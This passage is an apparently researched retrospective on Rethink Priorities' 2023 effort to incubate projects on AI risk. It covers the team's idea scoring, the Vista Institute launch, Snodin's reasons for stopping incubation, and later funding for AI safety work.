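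When a reader remarked on how much of the list was about AI, Buhl said the initial pool of ideas was uneven because the team's contacts knew more about AI. About 40% of the ideas in the pool concerned AI, 15% biological risks, 25% the movement and its infrastructure, and 20% everything else. AI's share rose to eleven of the final twenty ideas and four of the top five. The share for biological risks also rose, while almost none of the ideas in the "everything else" group remained. The bias in the pool therefore explains only part of the result. The rest came from the scoring and the team's assumption that AI made up most of the risk.

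Readers also objected to particular projects. One argued that the AI companies' own governance teams were much better placed to arrange coordination, and that the companies had since set up a forum for it. Kraprayoon largely agreed but still saw room to involve developers of open-source models. Another reader, who knew British policy work, saw little point in getting people into government jobs without giving them a clear idea of what to do there, and wanted the project to include think tanks and lobbying. Buhl answered that the project would include giving people the right knowledge and opportunities. She favoured good projects in several of these areas, although any one project might focus on a few kinds of job.

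A third reader asked why the list had nothing on raising money for AI safety. Kraprayoon said that when the team was collecting ideas, it had not been clear that the field was short of money rather than talented people. That answer is weak, because the team drew up the list months after FTX collapsed.

### A group to prepare for changes in AI

In December 2023 Buhl published a proposal for a group that would help organisations working on AI risk prepare for sudden changes over the next five years or so. She had originally written it as a candidate for the incubator, after about 20 hours of research. Rethink Priorities gave several examples of such changes, including:

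- an AI accident that suddenly makes strong political action possible
- convincing evidence that human-level AI is less than a year away
- a war between the United States and China
- a scandal or a hostile administration that leaves the US government unable to regulate advanced AI

The group would take one scenario at a time, work out the best response and compare it with what organisations would actually do. If the same gap appeared in several scenarios, the group would recommend ways to fill it now. It might also run simulation exercises to see how leaders coped under pressure. Buhl argued that each organisation had too little reason to do this work alone, because most of the benefit would go to others.

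As a trial, two people could spend a month on one scenario, at a cost of about $16,000 in salaries. This would be a cheap way to test whether they could produce useful advice, but a weaker test of whether busy leaders would act on it, which Buhl also saw as a difficulty. She worried too that anyone able to run the group well might do more good working directly on AI governance, and that people had already thought enough about strategy to make important new insights hard to find. She was "moderately excited" about the idea but did not strongly recommend it, and she said the team had published it because it was nearly finished, not because it was the best they had.

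### Snodin's verdict on the method

That same month, Snodin wrote, with fairly low confidence, that the weighted factor model "wasn't the best choice". When a reader asked why, he said that, as far as he remembered, the results had not been very different from the team's first intuitions. The scorers had also understood little about each project when they filled the model in. His explanation is convincing, because two minutes is only enough time to record a first impression. The scoring was quick, but it determined which ideas got further attention.

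He suggested two alternatives. The first was to talk to the people at the centre of work on AI risk until the team understood their views well. Snodin thought their knowledge of the field outweighed the risk of groupthink. The team had asked experts for comments in 2023, but only on ideas that had already scored well. If three generalists underrated an idea in their two minutes, nobody with more knowledge was likely to correct the mistake.

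He also suggested building deep knowledge and contacts in one area, such as US policy on AI, before considering specific projects. This might have spared the team at least one surprise, when it found an area much more crowded than a fairly thorough first look had indicated. Leung, Clifford and Kagan had given a similar warning in 2021 about incubators without experience in their area.

Both alternatives require a team to choose its field first. A broad scoring model is more useful to a team that is still deciding between AI, pandemics and nuclear war, as this one was until June 2023. Once it had chosen AI, it needed to know which projects the field was missing and who could run them, which it could not learn from generalists' scores.

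## What was launched, and why Snodin turned away from incubation

The team seriously considered 19 of the roughly 300 ideas it had collected in 2023. It looked for founders for four of them, and one got a founding team, which was due to start work in January 2024. Snodin gave these figures in a post on 19 December 2023 announcing that the team was moving away from incubation.

He did not name the other three ideas. When the team was asking for money on Manifund earlier, it had picked three projects from its June list to investigate further: preparing people for AI policy work, better technology for monitoring and evaluating AI systems, and a crisis planning unit. The first became the new project, and the last became the proposal Buhl published. Snodin did not mention the monitoring idea in December.

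### Founders for an AI policy programme

The new project was "field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US". Field building means drawing people into a line of work and giving them courses, mentors and contacts. In its advertisement for a founder, which closed on 25 September 2023, Rethink Priorities argued that people who wanted to do research on AI safety or AI governance already had programmes to guide them, but that students who wanted to work directly on policy had much less guidance. With some help, more of these students might work for members of Congress, federal agencies or think tanks in Washington.

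The founder would begin with a cheap pilot, such as a policy competition on a campus within the first three months. One person could do the job full time or two could share it, and the pay was $4,500 to $6,500 a month for full-time work. Rethink Priorities offered seed money, research help, an advisory committee and introductions to funders, and its Special Projects team would help with operations. The founder would have to apply for any grants after the pilot.

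The team chose Coby Joseph and Aishwarya Saxena, who had never worked together. Joseph had founded a university-based charity, Music Matters, which raised $300,000 in three years. Saxena, a lawyer with a doctorate and a background in climate and nuclear law, had run legal affairs and partnerships at a legal software start-up. They had four to six months to design and run a pilot, according to Manifund's *Field building in universities for AI policy careers in the US*.

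Rethink Priorities guaranteed up to $50,000 to support the founders for up to four months and was asking Open Philanthropy for six months of salaries. Another $25,000, for venues and other pilot costs, came through Manifund. Araújo wrote the Manifund application, was going to help oversee the project, and supplied the full $25,000 as a grantmaker on the site. He disclosed these connections and explained that other grantmakers could not decide before the January start. The grant solved the timing problem, but the project still had to convince a large funder that had no part in creating it.

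### The Vista Institute

The pilot appears to have grown into the Vista Institute for AI Policy, which Saxena co-directs. In *Seeking New Impactful Projects To Support in 2025*, Rethink Priorities lists Vista among the projects it supported in 2024. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $846,265 for Vista's running costs and field building, more than thirty times the size of the pilot grant.

In 2025 Vista held a workshop and ran two online courses, one on national security law and one on AI agents and the law, with 85 participants in total. Rethink Priorities reported that the courses made participants more confident in applying legal doctrine to AI and more likely to pursue a career in AI policy, but gave no figures for either. According to Granted AI, a site that lists grants, Vista also has a fellowship for students and recent graduates, who do their own research or assist law professors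 and policy experts.

Vista is a little different from what the team advertised, which was meant to send students into policy jobs. Open Philanthropy describes Vista as an academic organisation focused on law and policy. In December 2023 the team was also planning to publish a separate proposal for attracting legal talent to AI governance, and Vista's courses look closer to that idea. The change suits a founder who is a lawyer, and it fits Snodin's argument in May that the match between founder and project may matter as much as the choice of project.

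Saxena said that Vista could not have managed the logistics of its fundraising and first academic workshop without the Special Projects team, which also hired Vista's director of programme strategy. Rethink Priorities printed this in an appeal for donations, where readers would expect praise, but Saxena described specific help. This suggests that practical support after the launch mattered a good deal, and that part of the credit belongs to a team whose main job was not incubation.

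### The results against the May targets

A launch in early January was about two months later than the May strategy had planned. Snodin said the team had given its other goals lower priority or fallen behind on them. He thought the goals had been quite ambitious, and he took the team's pace as only a small to moderate reason to doubt that it could do this kind of incubation. The launch target was fairly easy to meet, since it required only that two people had started work on a pilot.

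The team had also been running an AI advocacy project itself since June. The project grew out of the research on project ideas and had taken about 0.4 FTE-years of work by December. Snodin counted it among the year's main results and said it had helped AI advocacy efforts, but he did not say what the project was or how it had helped, so it is hard to give it much weight.

### Two launches a year

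Snodin estimated, very roughly, that five full-time people with a similar mix of skills would launch about two projects a year. He based this on the two teams' staff time and output between 1 April and 1 December. Four people on the Existential Security team worked for those eight months, and about one person from Special Projects helped for the last four, for a total of 36 months of work. Subtracting about five months for the advocacy project leaves 31, which is close to Snodin's figure of 2.5 FTE-years.

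The rest is simple:

1 launch ÷ 2.5 FTE-years = 0.4 launches per FTE-year

0.4 × 5 FTE = 2 launches a year

The arithmetic is correct, but a single launch can't establish a rate. Suppose launches happen at random around a steady average. A team of five that averages one launch every two years would have about a 22% chance of at least one launch in 2.5 FTE-years of work. A team of five that averages six a year would have about a 20% chance of at most one. The team's record is compatible with both rates, although one is twelve times the other.

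If the advocacy project also counts as a launch, the team started two projects with 2.9 FTE-years of work, and the estimate rises to about 3.4 a year. If Joseph and Saxena had pulled out before January, the estimate would have been zero. Snodin made the estimate a few weeks before the launch.

He also did not estimate what a launch cost. At the team's 2022 cost of about $13,200 per FTE month, 2.5 FTE-years would come to roughly $400,000, and the new project also had about $65,000 in starting funds. Rethink Priorities expected to spend about $11.4 million in 2023 and put 10% of its spending, or about $1.1 million, into existential security. That larger figure also covers the months of planning before April, Zhang's separate research and a share of the organisation's running costs. The one launch therefore cost somewhere between half a million dollars and a little over a million.

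Whether this was good value depends on how much Vista reduces the risk from AI, which the number of launches can't measure. Estimating that would require knowing how many of the 85 participants went into AI policy because of the courses, what they achieved there, and what they and the founders would have done otherwise. Snodin thought that AI projects had an unusually high potential to do net harm, so launching twice as many would not necessarily have done twice as much good.

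### Why he stopped

Slow progress was not one of Snodin's three main reasons for moving away from incubation. He warned that he generally held the views in the post with fairly low confidence, and that his colleagues might not share them.

Snodin wrote most about funding. Funders were setting a higher standard for new projects than he had expected, even after allowing for the losses since the middle of 2022. They were also more sceptical of incubation than he had realised, and they took longer to decide. He argued that creating projects is less valuable to the movement when funding is scarce. The shortage also made it hard to offer founders any security or to hire people with experience of this work. The team had to spend more time raising money for itself and might have had to close at a bad moment, though Snodin acknowledged that it had not tried every source of funding.

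He also found AI projects harder to incubate than others. They rarely had a product or gave quick feedback, so experience of ordinary start-ups was less useful. Founders needed to know the field and the people in it, and to have a strong personal motive to reduce extreme risks, because a careless project could do harm. That made experienced entrepreneurs from outside effective altruism, one of the groups the team had first hoped to recruit, much less suitable. Many of the ideas also did not need a new organisation; a research agenda, for instance, needed an existing group willing to take it up.

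This was partly because the team itself had decided in June to move four generalists into the field where generalists had the least to offer founders.

His third reason was that there were fewer strong founders than he had expected. Few candidates for the university project had the skills the team most wanted, such as good knowledge of careers in US policy. The movement's usual sources of talent, such as the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, also had fewer compelling leads than he had hoped. He was especially unsure about this reason because the team had run only one full founder search and could not offer much financial security, which might have put off the most experienced people.

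That second point matters because someone with a good job in Washington would have had to leave it for a modest monthly stipend and a pilot lasting a few months. One search isn't enough to establish whether strong founders were scarce or saw the offer and stayed where they were. Snodin also reported that several exciting potential founders, already well connected in the movement, had asked the team for help without prompting. The team did not try very hard to help them and could not offer much. Some good founders evidently existed, and they may have wanted support with their own plans rather than an idea from someone else's list.

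Funding is the most convincing of the three reasons. The team could have learned more about AI or made founders a better offer, but either would have taken money and time it did not have.

### What the team never tried

Snodin listed five other approaches that he thought promising:

- reaching out to traditional entrepreneurs and trying to bridge the cultural gap between them and effective altruism
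- training a group of potential founders together and letting them try out different partners, as Charity Entrepreneurship does
- making a sustained effort to meet particular people and pitch an idea to them
- finding very promising founders and designing projects around them
- hiring a founder in residence for twelve months

The first, fourth and fifth are close to the experiments the team had planned in May. When the team asked on Manifund for money for a founder in residence, at least one person who looked like a strong candidate had already expressed interest. By December, Snodin thought funding for such programmes was very difficult to get. The team therefore gave up incubation after completing one search with one method, and its experience is weak evidence about the other five.

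He often advised people thinking of starting an incubator to found something themselves first. This would help them advise founders, attract good ones and win over funders, and might also teach them about the field. He thought an ideal team would have a lot of experience of incubation or of building several successful projects, and enough expertise to generate good ideas rather than just collect them. It would also be able to fund founders, be very good at finding and vetting them, and believe in the work strongly enough to withstand scepticism.

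He did not think all of this was necessary, but his own team had fallen far short of it. Its members had worked on existential risk for one to five years. Peter Wildeford, whom they reported to, had started several non-profits, but the four had little track record of their own apart from Condor Camp and EA Pathfinder.

A reader of the post went further and doubted that a small new team was the right way to start a project. Larger think tanks already have staff, money, contacts and a reputation, so the reader thought they could probably get a project going more effectively than founders starting from nothing. People with incubation skills could then work inside those organisations. Snodin's team was thinking along similar lines, since it now planned to consider running important projects itself instead of looking for outside founders by default. The drawback is that an existing organisation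 has its own priorities and may drop a project that an independent founder would have kept going. Vista ended up in between, with its own directors but Rethink Priorities as its legal home.

### Where the team went

The Existential Security team did not last long enough to build a record of running projects itself. A reader of Rethink Priorities' review of 2023 was surprised that the staff list no longer included anyone under existential security or AI governance. A staff member replied that people from both teams were now working "under a new banner".

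The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is a think tank that Rethink Priorities set up to reduce risks from the most advanced AI systems. It does research and tries to strengthen coordination and the supply of talent in AI governance, according to Rethink Priorities' *Introducing the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy*. Araújo and Kraprayoon were already at IAPS when Joseph and Saxena were about to start, and they advised the new project from there. Araújo later became IAPS's director of programmes, in charge of talent, field building and events, according to its *The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy Appoints Jenny Marron*. So at least half of the four-person team ended up with their former colleagues from AI governance, roughly as everyone would have if the team had chosen to merge at the end of 2022.

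Wildeford later stepped down as co-chief executive of Rethink Priorities to focus on AI, and Rethink Priorities announced that he would keep advising IAPS. The institute was due to become fully independent in 2026.

Snodin went elsewhere. On his forum profile, Bruckamp says he worked as a project manager at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems. He then became a contractor for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, and worked on evaluations for its "time horizon" benchmark. The benchmark tracks how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it would take a skilled person. He is now a research scientist at SaferAI, a non-profit working on AI risk, where he leads model evaluations. None of these jobs involved starting an organisation, but they gave him the close knowledge of AI that he thought his team had lacked.

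### Did funding improve?

Snodin expected conditions to improve significantly in about one to two years, or between December 2024 and December 2025. He applied this in one place to projects on existential risk from AI in general, and in another to incubating them. The more general prediction has proved more accurate.

Money for AI safety research was available by 2025. In a review that Rethink Priorities commissioned, Michael Dickens listed recent calls for proposals from the UK AI Security Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Life Institute and an industry fund. But he thought technical research was considerably better funded than policy work, and that policy research got much more than policy advocacy. A summary by Rethink Priorities, using what it called quick estimates, put spending on getting safety ideas adopted at less than a tenth of spending on research. Much of what Snodin's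 team had wanted to launch was in these less-funded areas, though Vista's large grant shows that a policy project could still be well funded.

New projects that Rethink Priorities supported also had more to spend. The projects supported by its Special Projects team spent $5.1 million in 2023 and were forecast to spend $6.45 million in 2024 and $7.7 million in 2025. These figures are only a rough guide, because not all of the projects worked on AI and some were already well established. By the end of 2025 the team had received 195 requests for support and taken on 15 projects, according to Rethink Priorities' *Special Projects*.

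This service grew while incubation stopped, partly because of how each is funded. Special Projects charges fees, typically starting at 14% for a new project, and looks for projects that already have or expect funding. An incubator has to pay its staff for months before it has any project to charge.

There were also some signs of new support for founders. Joe O'Brien, one of the team's 2022 fellows, later held an AI Safety Entrepreneurship Fellowship, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In 2026 a new managing director at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) wrote that many of the institutions needed for AI do not exist yet and that philanthropy has a critical role in cultivating them. That is much more favourable to new organisations than the mood Snodin described in 2023, though it is not a commitment to fund incubators.

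Rethink Priorities' own experience is less encouraging. In late 2025 it announced an AI Strategy team that would look for gaps in the field, advise decision-makers and, where it seemed worthwhile, incubate projects such as institutions to hold AI companies accountable. It needed $270,000 to employ two researchers for a year, or $525,000 for four, about the size of Snodin's team. At the end of September 2025, almost two years after his forecast, it had set aside only $15,000.

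It was also starting with the kind of search that Snodin had come to doubt. Rethink Priorities had asked Dickens for a broad review of AI safety that would turn up neglected opportunities. He narrowed it to two areas, advocacy about existential risk from AI and the effects of advanced AI on animals, and spent three months on them. He had far more than two minutes for each idea, and he spoke to people who worked in policy, but he acknowledged that he had no policy background himself. His top ideas included talking to policymakers about the risk and drafting legislation. Either would need people with knowledge of how government works, which Snodin's team had struggled to find in 2023.

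The plan did move ahead. In *kierangreig's Quick takes* (2025), Kieran Greig invited people to express interest in analyst jobs, and in January 2026 he announced that Rethink Priorities was looking for someone to lead the team. Its job advert, *AI Strategy Team Lead*, listed a salary of $120,000 to $200,000 a year and duties that included supporting the incubation of new projects.
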